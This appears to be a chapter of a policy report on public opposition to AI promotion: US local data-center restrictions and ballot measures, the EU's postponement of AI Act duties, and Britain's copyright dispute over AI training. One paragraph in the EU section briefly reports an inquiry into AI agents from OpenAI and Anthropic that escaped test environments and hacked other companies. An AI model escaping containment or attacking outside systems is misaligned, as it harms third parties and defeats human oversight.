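While AI super PACs fought over seats in Congress, many Americans opposed data centers at zoning hearings and town councils. AI companies train and run their models in these large buildings full of computers, which need land, electricity and often water for cooling. By October 2026, local governments in 445 US counties had adopted 603 restrictions on data centers, 534 of them that year (Miklian, 2026, *Data Center Constructions in the United States*). In November, voters voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

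Electricity costs, water, noise and secret negotiations explain much of this opposition, and there is little sign that promotion of AI caused it. Executives' predictions about jobs and their closeness to President Trump may have helped make it a national issue, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### What a town can refuse

A developer needs suitable zoning, building permits, power and usually water, and many also want tax breaks. Local officials control several of these, and residents can attend the hearings, demand a referendum or remove the officials. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port authority officials, according to Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy. State regulators decide who pays for new power lines and plants. In 2025 Democrats won seats on Georgia's utility commission, their first statewide victories of this kind in nearly two decades. In an article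 excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists, one of the winners said voters' main concern was affordability, with data centers "a very close second".

The most common restriction is a moratorium, which stops officials from approving new projects for a set time, often while they write permanent rules. In March 2026 the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more for 180 days. A moratorium may not stop the data center that residents organized against, because officials can exempt projects already under review. The Birmingham council let two projects that were already seeking permits continue under the old rules.

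Developers often settle much of a deal before the public hears about it. Nondisclosure agreements have sometimes prevented local officials from naming the developer or saying how much electricity a project would use, according to the technology newsletter Gradient Flow. In Waterloo, Iowa, residents found out that the city had promised a developer tax breaks and a site for one dollar, Miklian reports. They demanded a pause on new data centers, and the council adopted one. Such secret deals are a small-scale example of Culpepper's quiet politics. Secrecy gives a company time to secure land and promises, but residents who discover a nearly finished deal can then object to the secrecy as well as the building.

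### Who joins, and how towns learn from one another

Gradient Flow describes environmentalists, labor populists, social conservatives and AI safety advocates trying to slow data center construction for different reasons. The alliance resembles the one against federal pre-emption. Some liberal activists said data centers were the first issue in years on which they could work with neighbors who had voted for Trump. Black environmental organizers had been fighting such projects for years before the November vote, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026).

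Local officials are usually more favorable to data centers than residents are. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, searched nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings. The share that mentioned data centers rose from under 1 percent in early 2023 to almost 10 percent in the spring of 2026. An AI model then classified the tone of each discussion. When only officials spoke, the share of positive discussions was nearly 25 percentage points higher than the share of negative ones. When members of the public did most of the talking, the negative share was about 60 points higher. People with complaints are more likely to attend a hearing, so the average resident is probably less hostile than these meetings suggest.

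Speakers at these meetings mentioned data centers in other cities about as often as taxes. A lawyer for developers told Commercial Observer that local governments are not against data centers until "one big story" spreads on Instagram or TikTok. Of the 445 counties with restrictions, 256 had no recorded data center project, which also suggests that councils were reacting to what they had heard from elsewhere.

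Miklian tested whether opposition groups spread restrictions from county to county. In an ordinary month, about one county in 900 adopted its first restriction. The rate was about one in 11 for counties that bordered a recent adopter and shared an opposition group with it, and about one in 14 for counties that shared a group but no border. But groups may choose to work in counties that are already receptive. After Miklian accounted for state, month and other factors, both results were consistent with no effect. The records of which groups worked where are also poor. In a check of 100 records, the sources fully supported the named group in only seven.

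### How much construction it has stopped

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives the largest estimate: local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. That roughly matched all of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same three months.

These figures need some caution. Exponent found that an earlier Data Center Watch report listed several large projects as blocked although no local group had opposed them. Some of the companies had instead submitted a similar proposal nearby. Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026) reports that Heatmap News counted only 20 cancellations after local opposition in the same quarter of 2026, though that was double the previous record. The two counts are compatible, since most of the 75 projects may only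 have been delayed. Miklian followed 898 projects with known announcement dates. By October 2026, developers had started building 388 and cancelled 95 (about 11 percent), some for financial or technical reasons.

Restrictions seem to stop fewer projects than a simple comparison suggests. Developers had started 16 percent of projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement, compared with 47 percent of other projects. But most projects in the restricted counties were announced in 2026, so developers had little time to start them. After Miklian adjusted for announcement date and size, the gap fell to about 8 percentage points and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

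The gap was smallest where residents had protested before the restriction. Developers had started 17 of 71 projects in those counties, but only one of 39 in counties that imposed restrictions without any recorded protest. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something specific to organize against, but also exempts the project from a moratorium on new applications.

### The November ballot measures

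Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists the 41 local measures for the elections website Ballotpedia.

| What the measure would do | Measures | Voters' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Ban large ones, or nearly all of them | 12 | Approved |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Approved |
| Apply zoning to land outside towns | 2 | Approved |
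| Require voters' approval for certain projects | 2 | Approved |
| Require financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Approved |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezone or open specific sites for data centers | 5 | Rejected |
| Uphold a village's terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
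| Require a review of certain developments | 1 | Rejected |

The exception is Harwood, North Dakota, in the last row, where voters declined to add an obstacle. Some of the approved measures still allow data centers. In Grove City, Ohio, for example, voters must now approve any development that covers more than 50 acres or uses more than 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

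Miklian counted 42 questions in 39 places and found that the restrictive side won every one. His list must therefore leave out Harwood. The restrictive side's share of the vote ranged from 60 to 88 percent, with a median of 77 percent. Trump carried 29 of the 38 places for which Miklian could match 2024 results. In Trenton, Ohio, where Trump won 77 percent of the two-party vote, almost 80 percent of voters chose the restrictive side.

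Such measures tend to reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute, so a similar vote in every American town would probably be closer. Still, the margins were too large to be the work of a small group of activists.

### What companies offered

Companies have mostly promised jobs and tax revenue. An industry spokesperson told Pluribus News that communities across the country were already receiving "significant, tangible benefits". Companies can also promise to pay for grid upgrades, keep household electricity rates from rising and treat their wastewater, but people in many communities don't believe them, according to Gradient Flow. Support for data centers fell despite such promises, though it might have fallen further without them.

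Trump had technology companies sign a "ratepayer protection pledge" to cover their own electricity costs. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* called it "too little, too late" because utilities had typically spread the cost of new grid equipment across all their customers. Oregon went further with a law that requires sites using 20 megawatts or more to pay their own share.

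Offers have worked in some places, especially on abandoned industrial land. Jay, Maine, lost its paper mill in 2023 and struggled to find another use for the site before approving a data center there. Maine's legislature later passed an 18-month moratorium that would have been the first statewide ban on large data centers. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports that Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, saying she would have signed it with an exemption for Jay. The veto is good evidence for the permissive coalition because one town's interest in a project was enough to stop a statewide restriction, though it came from a local deal more than from general enthusiasm about AI.

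In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, the electronics company Foxconn had promised 13,000 jobs but created about 1,000. The land was already cleared, and Gradient Flow reports that Microsoft was expected to pay the village about $19.6 million in property tax in 2026, or about $700 for each of its roughly 28,000 residents. People in Janesville, also in Wisconsin, were more suspicious of a similar offer from a developer willing to clean up a contaminated General Motors site. In November, voters there decided that any development of the site costing more than $450 million would need their approval.

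Paying residents directly might also reduce opposition. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, surveyed more than 3,200 adults in June. It asked those who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. The institute estimated that paying $10,000 to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is about 14 percent of the average value of the projects on Data Center Watch's list, so a developer might be able to afford it. But people's answers to a hypothetical offer do not reliably predict how they would vote, and Gradient Flow argues that a larger payment can look like an attempt to buy consent.

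The timing also suggests that this promotion did not provoke the opposition. Data Center Watch had already counted 142 activist groups in 24 states by the spring of 2025, and the pledge on electricity costs was a response to complaints about bills. None of these studies compares towns where companies promoted their projects heavily with similar towns where they did not, so promotion may still have had a smaller effect.

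### What opponents say

In March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, compared with 53 percent who opposed a nuclear power plant, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. When Gallup asked people in April to explain their views in their own words, half of opponents mentioned resource use, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent naming energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills.

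Other surveys rank these complaints differently, partly because their questions differed. Clark and colleagues asked people for their biggest environmental concern, and 45 percent chose electricity use while 27 percent chose water. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reported on a Harvard poll in which concern about a community's quality of life mattered twice as much as concern about electricity prices.

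Some of these fears rest on bad information. The blogger Andy Masley traced a widely repeated claim that data centers raised electricity bills by 267 percent. The figure referred to a wholesale price at one point on the grid, near a closed nuclear plant, not to household bills. Masley thinks years of alarming coverage explain most of the opposition, though he admits that this explanation suits him because he has long argued that people misunderstand data centers. Heatmap News' *Data Centers Are the New NIMBY Battleground* found that opposition appears most often where companies propose and build the most projects, as it does with renewable energy.

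### Whether AI made it a national cause

Miquel Vila, lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told Fortune that opponents increasingly see data centers as "the embodiment of AI" and hope to stop AI by blocking their construction. Milltown Partners, a communications firm that advises AI companies, surveyed 6,872 registered voters in May 2026 and found that only 8 percent of opponents knew of a data center near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

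Opposition from people with no data center nearby does not establish that AI is the reason. They may have read about another town's water or power bills, as Masley's explanation would predict. In Gallup's open question, 14 percent of opponents expressed negative views of AI in general and 13 percent had a specific concern about it. At most 27 percent therefore mentioned AI, and fewer if some people did both. Opinion of AI had also changed little since the release of ChatGPT, while opinion of data centers fell sharply. Heatmap News found voters evenly split on a nearby data center in August 2025, but opposed by 71 to 21 percent in May 2026.

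The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of frequent users. Frequent users were not similarly unconcerned about data centers, which is another reason to separate views on data centers from views on AI.

AI probably still matters to more people than Gallup's results suggest. When the University of Virginia researchers listed five possible influences, including AI development, nearly 80 percent of opponents said all five had affected their view. Listing a reason encourages people to agree with it, so the true share is likely between the two results. A steady dislike of AI could also have had little political effect until people had data centers to oppose.

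Some AI executives have predicted that their products will replace large numbers of workers. Axios reports that these warnings are giving critics arguments to use, and Gradient Flow argues that the executives originally made them to impress investors and recruits. These predictions are the most plausible way the industry's own publicity added to the opposition to data centers. But few opponents mentioned AI without being prompted, and fear for jobs can be only part of what concerned those who did.

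Executives' ties to Trump also don't fully explain the opposition. Trump told communities to "let data reign", and in *‘There Is One Fight’*, an opinionated 404 Media article, Koebler (2026) interprets the November election as a rejection of the technology billionaires around him. If anger at Trump were the main cause, the places he won should have been friendlier to data centers, but they were not. These ties may have made some Democrats angrier. Gallup found that 56 percent of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39 percent of Republicans, but Democrats' greater concern about the environment could also explain this difference.

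Candidates tried to connect the local complaints to national politics. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about technology companies in 136 races for Congress or governor, compared with two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. In Alaska's Senate race, Democrat Mary Peltola blamed data centers for rising bills. Other advertisements tied Republicans to Elon Musk or Jeff Bezos, and one attacked Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina for receiving support from an AI super PAC.

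Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants Democrats to campaign on this subject, makes an uneven comparison between a number of races and a number of advertisements. The 2026 search also included terms such as "surveillance" and "kids online", while the earlier figure covers only mentions of "Big Tech". The increase is surely real, but its size is uncertain. The advertisements came too late to have started the movement, since the search began on July 1, 2026, three months after Data Center Watch had counted 833 opposition groups.

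## The European Union: from the AI Act to its postponement

Unlike the US Congress, the European Union has passed a broad AI law, the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. It then postponed much of the Act before it took effect. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 delays the duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months. More than 130 civil society organizations and unions had asked the European Commission not to reopen the Act. They helped to save a public register of AI systems but did not prevent the delay.

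Companies and governments that wanted lighter rules therefore got much of what they asked for. They failed most clearly on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. They could not get the rules for these models made voluntary in 2023 or paused in 2025.

### The attempt to make the rules voluntary

The Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must agree on the text. By autumn 2023, negotiators were making progress on a tiered approach, with stricter requirements for more powerful models. In November, Germany, France and Italy turned against it under pressure from their own AI companies, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). These companies included Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, which were building general-purpose models.

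In a joint paper, the three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Despite the word "mandatory", companies could choose whether to sign. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that the code would bind those that did, with no sanctions at first. The governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Andreessen Horowitz made a similar argument against California's SB 1047 in 2024.

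This argument has some merit, because a model that ranks job applicants harms nobody until an employer uses it. But a small company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model usually cannot inspect how the developer trained it. If the law covered only applications, the small company would be responsible for faults that only the developer could find or fix.

The Commission responded with a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the requirements overall. On November 28, AI experts wrote to the German government, warning that people would see an AI Act without rules for these models as a historic failure. Parliament also wanted binding rules.

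The law negotiators agreed on in December kept binding duties for general-purpose models. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Some of these duties do not apply to open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's bills.

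The Act kept a weaker form of the three governments' idea. Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, but they have the same duties whether or not they sign it. National AI companies had persuaded three of the EU's largest governments and still lost on the main point. The experts' letter may have helped, but a simpler explanation is that the Act could not become law without Parliament's consent.

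### From safety to competitiveness

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules were due to take effect in stages by August 2027. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission on why Europe was falling behind the United States economically. He thought excessive and inconsistent regulation was holding back European technology companies. Opponents of strict rules could now cite a respected European official who was not selling an AI product.

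In February 2025, the Commission set out a plan to simplify EU law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Commission also withdrew a planned directive on liability for harm from AI that month. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced at an AI summit in Paris that Europe was "open for AI and for business".

President Trump's new administration pushed in the same direction. At Davos, Paris and Munich, its officials presented foreign regulation as an attack on American companies, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. But this pressure could also make European officials more stubborn. The institute observed that being seen to give in would embarrass them, and that digital rules were one of the EU's few sources of leverage in its trade dispute with the United States.

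In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. Within days the Commission publicly ruled out a pause, but on November 19 it proposed one for high-risk systems only.

Some high-risk systems are stand-alone products used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Providers of both kinds must manage risks, keep records, and ensure human oversight and accuracy.

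The proposal belonged to a package called the Digital Omnibus, which also reopened EU privacy law. Besides delaying the high-risk duties, the Commission wanted to delete a registration requirement. The Act lets a provider decide that its own system is not high-risk even though people use it in a high-risk area, but the provider must then enter the system in a public database. Nine campaign groups pointed out in *The AI Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), that without this requirement regulators might not even know which companies had exempted themselves.

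### The campaign against the Omnibus

Opponents organized before the Commission had published anything, because a draft had leaked. EDRi's *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return* describes a joint letter in which 127 civil society organizations and unions, later 133, called the plan "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". Agence Europe's *European Parliament up in arms over Commission’s plan* reports that the Social Democrats, the Greens, the liberal group Renew and the Left also criticized the draft.

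On the day of the proposal, campaigners put up billboards and hundreds of posters around Brussels (Balanced Economy Project, *Brussels campaigners call on Ursula von der Leyen*). They later projected slogans onto EU buildings before a meeting of European leaders. The campaign group WeMove Europe started a petition in January 2026.

Sixty organizations, independent public authorities and individuals also asked legislators specifically to keep the registration requirement, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus*. Digital Watch's *Civil society urges stronger EU AI Act protections* reports that ARTICLE 19, a free expression group, and more than 40 others sent another letter in April. They objected that the Commission had not carried out an impact assessment or an adequate public consultation, according to Amnesty International's *Open Letter*. Many of the same groups took part in several of these efforts,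 so the 133 signatories of the first letter are the best measure of the campaign's breadth, though that number doesn't show how many ordinary Europeans cared.

The campaigners' slogans suggest a reaction against the promoters. People vs Big Tech's *Stop the digital rollback* tells EU leaders to "Fight for us, not for Trump’s billionaires", and WeMove Europe's *Keep Big Tech Accountable!* (2026) urges them not to "bend to Big Tech". But the groups were defending existing laws against a specific proposal, much as the American attorneys general were when Congress tried to override state AI laws. Enthusiasm for AI in Brussels had not by itself produced a comparable campaign. Slogans also reflect what organizers think will motivate people, which may differ from the organizers' own reasons for joining the campaign.

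### What changed and when

Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament supported a delay but wanted fixed dates and a ban on "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. Parliament and Council negotiators reached a deal on May 7, and Parliament approved it on June 16. The Council adopted it on June 29, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The amendment took effect six days before most of the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin.

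| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on nudification systems and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
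| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

For some products, the delay could become a permanent exemption. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), lets a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline keep selling the same model afterward, as long as the design does not change significantly. So a company that sells its first copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk duties. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the later deadline gives stand-alone products 16 more months to qualify. EDRi warns that this encourages companies to rush products to market. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

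The amendment also removed AI in machinery from most of the Act. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into EU machinery law by August 2028. Employers no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough; they only have to take steps to help them learn about it.

The campaign defeated the Commission on registration, so providers that exempt themselves still have to register. But they no longer have to state publicly why they consider a system low-risk or in which countries they sell it. Researchers who find a system in the database therefore cannot see the provider's reasoning, which they would need in order to challenge it.

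Other changes made the law stricter. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, gained sole responsibility for supervising many products that companies build on their own models. The nudification ban covers any system designed to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems designed for other purposes, such as general chatbots, if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images with them and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

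### The final vote

The 423 votes for the amendment came mostly from centrist parties, including some that had attacked the leaked draft seven months earlier. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* breaks down the result by political group.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (center-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
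| Social Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe (hard right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Members without a group | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 423 | 57 | 174 |

The Left was the only group that mostly voted no, though half of the members without a group also voted no. The Social Democrats and Greens had a reason to accept the deal, since it kept the register and added the nudification ban. Rejecting it in June would also have let the original August deadline arrive without an agreement. Nationality mattered too. Of the 73 French members who voted, 57 abstained and only seven voted in favor. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, reports that French liberals and Socialists largely abstained even though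 their political groups mostly supported the deal.

The amendment would have passed by 390 to 57 even without the votes in favor from the three groups that Meta had courted. Those groups supplied only 33 votes for the final text and 135 of the 174 abstentions. This complicates a common account of the lobbying, in which Meta and the far right were forming an alliance. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, thought so, and found that Meta had met far-right and hard-right members of Parliament 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with once in the whole previous term.

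### Why the opposition could not stop the delay

The best explanation for the delay is that the technical standards were late. These standards turn general duties, such as "accuracy", into tests that a company can carry out. Without them, a maker of hiring software would have had to guess in August 2026 what a regulator would accept. Many governments had also been slow to set up enforcement authorities. EDRi argued that the Commission should have provided guidance and resources instead of reopening the law. That might have worked in 2024, but by the spring of 2026 the campaigners were asking legislators to keep a deadline that neither companies nor regulators were ready for.

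Late standards were no reason to delete the registration requirement, and the machinery exemption owed more to national interests. EDRi calls machinery the "central political battleground" of the final negotiations and attributes the outcome to pressure from industry and the German government. Germany has a large machine-building industry and more weight in the Council than most other countries. National governments also had an interest in a delay because it gave them more time to set up the authorities they were supposed to have ready.

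The industry had money and access. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose by about a third, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. The figures come from the EU's transparency register, where organizations declare their lobbying budgets. Meta alone declared more than €10 million, and the ten biggest technology companies outspent the ten biggest in pharmaceuticals, finance and cars, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. But these budgets cover every digital law, so they do not show how much companies spent on the AI Act.

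In The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), the two groups examined eight major changes and found that seven closely matched industry positions. This is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because the groups compared the Commission's opening proposals with a large collection of lobbying papers. The Commission could also have reached some of the same conclusions on its own or heard them from governments.

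The final law gave companies and their trade associations only part of what they requested. The trade association CCIA wanted a delay until at least a year after guidance or standards became available, but the new dates apply even if standards are late again. DigitalEurope, another trade association, wanted to abolish registration, but the law kept it and shortened the form. Meta wanted to pause the implementation and enforcement of the whole Act, but the rules on general-purpose models took effect on schedule. The industry had the most success where legislators already had another reason to agree with it, as they did on the delay.

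Low public attention probably helped too. The nudification ban followed public anger about sexualized deepfakes on social media, according to Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. As Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict, legislators used a single amendment to tighten the rules on a subject that had angered the public and loosen them on one that few voters could have described.

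This comparison has limits. Few companies would defend nudification apps in public, so the ban might have passed easily even without the anger. Registration is at least as obscure as the high-risk deadlines, yet the campaigners won most of that argument. Their request was narrow, public authorities supported it, and keeping the register did not depend on an unfinished standard. The campaigners also lacked commercial pressure like that which supermarkets had put on producers of genetically modified food.

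### A chill or practical housekeeping

The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes different descriptions of the amendment from the two members who steered it through Parliament. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, told entrepreneurs "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said the amendment was meant to provide "legal certainty" and left the law's structure in place.

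McNamara's view is close to the official one. The amendment's preamble attributes the postponement to late standards and unprepared authorities, and says the changes do not reduce protection. An article in the National Law Review also warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause.

The AI Now Institute had already described a "regulatory chill" spreading through the EU in 2025, as policymakers came to see their digital rules as a liability. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group critical of the amendment, argues in *The AI Omnibus* that a delay is never "a neutral administrative step", because people lack the promised protections in the meantime. It also fears that companies will treat the period before a law takes effect as a second chance to weaken it.

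Housekeeping explains the new dates fairly well, but it does not explain the attempt to delete registration, and missing standards were not the reason for dropping the liability directive. *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for Parliament (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), also separates administrative simplification from more substantive changes in the package. The chill therefore seems real, but pro-innovation arguments may not have caused it by themselves. The AI Now Institute also attributes it to gains by right-wing parties, the growing treatment of AI as a security matter, and Trump. If the standards are ready by late 2027 and the Commission proposes another delay, lack of preparation will no longer be a plausible reason.

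The postponement does not affect the rules for general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

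By October the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked other companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the Act's first enforcement test. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, so the Commission might not be able to punish either company. The agents had escaped from test environments, and some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such testing.

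## Government-led promotion in Britain, Japan and South Korea

In Britain, Japan and South Korea, the government has been the leading promoter of AI, whereas the European Commission weakened its AI law partly because companies and member governments wanted lighter rules. British musicians, authors and publishers stopped their government from loosening copyright law for AI developers. Japan had already loosened its copyright law in 2018, before most artists had a reason to object, and has not tightened it since. South Korea passed a law that supports the industry and provides for fines, but has put off collecting them.

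Public optimism could partly explain why these governments promote AI and regulate it lightly, but it can't be the whole explanation. South Koreans are much more positive about AI than the British, and were before ChatGPT existed, yet South Korea is the only one of the three countries with a general AI law that includes fines.

### Britain's copyright proposal

In January 2025 the British government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan and a separate response, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response*. In the response's foreword, Prime Minister Keir Starmer called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". One of the plan's 50 recommendations was to make British rules on data mining "at least as competitive as the EU", according to Simmons & Simmons' *How can AI and copyright co-exist?* Data mining means using software to find patterns in large amounts of text, images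 or other material, and it includes training AI models. British law allows people to copy works for data mining without permission only if they are doing noncommercial research, so a company training a commercial model in Britain on copyrighted books or songs generally needs a license.

The government had proposed a change a month before the plan, in a consultation that began on December 17, 2024. The proposal would let developers train on any work they had lawful access to unless its owner had opted out in a form that software can read, such as an instruction on a website telling automated crawlers to stay away. The EU has a similar rule. Ministers said they preferred the opt-out, but the consultation paper also offered three other options: changing nothing, requiring licenses in all cases, or allowing training with no opt-out.

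The effect of this proposal depended on how many owners would opt out. If most did, developers would still need licenses for much of what they wanted, and several AI developers expected so many opt-outs that the change would hardly help them. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents individual creators, said that opting out large numbers of works would be "impossible". If opting out was difficult, the opt-out would protect few people and developers could use almost everything.

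### The campaign and the consultation

The creative industries had already opposed a similar proposal from the previous Conservative government, which would have allowed data mining for any purpose, with no opt-out. Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government launches AI Opportunities Action Plan* reports that the government abandoned the idea and that attempts to broker a voluntary agreement then failed. When Labour returned to the subject, its opponents were already organized and had arguments from the earlier dispute, which they had recently won.

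The Creative Rights in AI Coalition responded to the action plan within two days. It called the plan "deeply concerning" because ministers seemed to have chosen an option while the consultation was still open, according to Complete Music Update's *Copyright group says UK’s AI Opportunities Action Plan stance on data mining* (2025). The coalition also rejected the government's claim that the existing law was uncertain. In a statement carried in AOP's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, it argued that British law clearly required a license for commercial data mining, and that the only uncertainty was about who had been using creative work without permission.

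In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios, and newspapers ran a shared protest on their front pages. ALCS's *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), an interview published by a society that collects royalties for writers, names Elton John and Paul McCartney among the government's best-known critics. Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) calls the campaign "well-coordinated".

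The consultation received about 11,500 responses, and the government published two sets of results. The *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), from the science and technology department (DSIT), covers only people who used the online form. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also includes preferences sent by email.

| Preferred option | Online only (December 2025) | Online and email (March 2026) |
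|---|---|---|
| Require licenses in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| Change nothing | 7% | 10% |
| Allow training unless the owner opts out (the government's choice) | 3% | 3% |

More than 3,000 responses were based on templates written by campaigners and other interested groups. Even if all of these favored licensing, removing 3,000 of them would leave about 6,300 out of 8,500 responses, or 74 percent, in favor. So the templates do not explain the result. But people chose whether to take part, and most who did spoke for the creative industries, so the figures are good evidence of how well those industries had organized but not of what the British public thought. Phelan's later petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which sought to make AI companies disclose their training data, had 10,463 signatures by the fall of 2026, out of the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate.

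The government also lacked enthusiastic allies. Google supported a modified version of the opt-out, but several developers of large models wanted no opt-out. TechUK, the industry's trade association, reported that some of its members considered the proposal the "minimum bar necessary" to keep Britain competitive. The Startup Coalition pointed out that AI models "will still be trained on UK data" regardless of British law, because companies can train them abroad. The coalition meant this as an argument for reform, but it also suggests that keeping the existing law would give British creators little protection. The government concluded that it was uncertain how much investment a change would attract, because developers also choose a location for its energy costs, computers and support for start-ups.

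### Five defeats in the House of Lords

While the consultation was open, the dispute moved to Parliament, where the government was trying to pass a bill on other uses of data. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, proposed requiring AI developers to reveal which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, backed versions of her proposal five times.

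| Vote in the Lords, 2025 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| January 28 | 145 | 126 |
| May 12 | 272 | 125 |
| May 19 | 287 | 118 |
| June 2 | 242 | 116 |
| June 4 | 221 | 116 |

The elected House of Commons, where Labour had a large majority, rejected the proposal each time. By convention the Lords eventually gives way, and it did so in June. In return, the government promised to publish an economic assessment of all four options and a wider report on copyright and AI by March 18, 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal*.

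Kidron's supporters lost on disclosure but won a nine-month period in which the UK government had to study a proposal it had already said it preferred. In its March report, the government wrote that the opt-out was "no longer the government’s preferred way forward". It promised not to reform copyright until it was confident that a change would help both creators and the economy.

The government has done little since. In August 2026 it answered the petition on training data by promising to look at best practice. On October 13 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture, wrote to a minister to ask which department was now in charge. In her letter, House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the government would begin the consultation on digital copies of people's voices and faces that it had planned for that summer.

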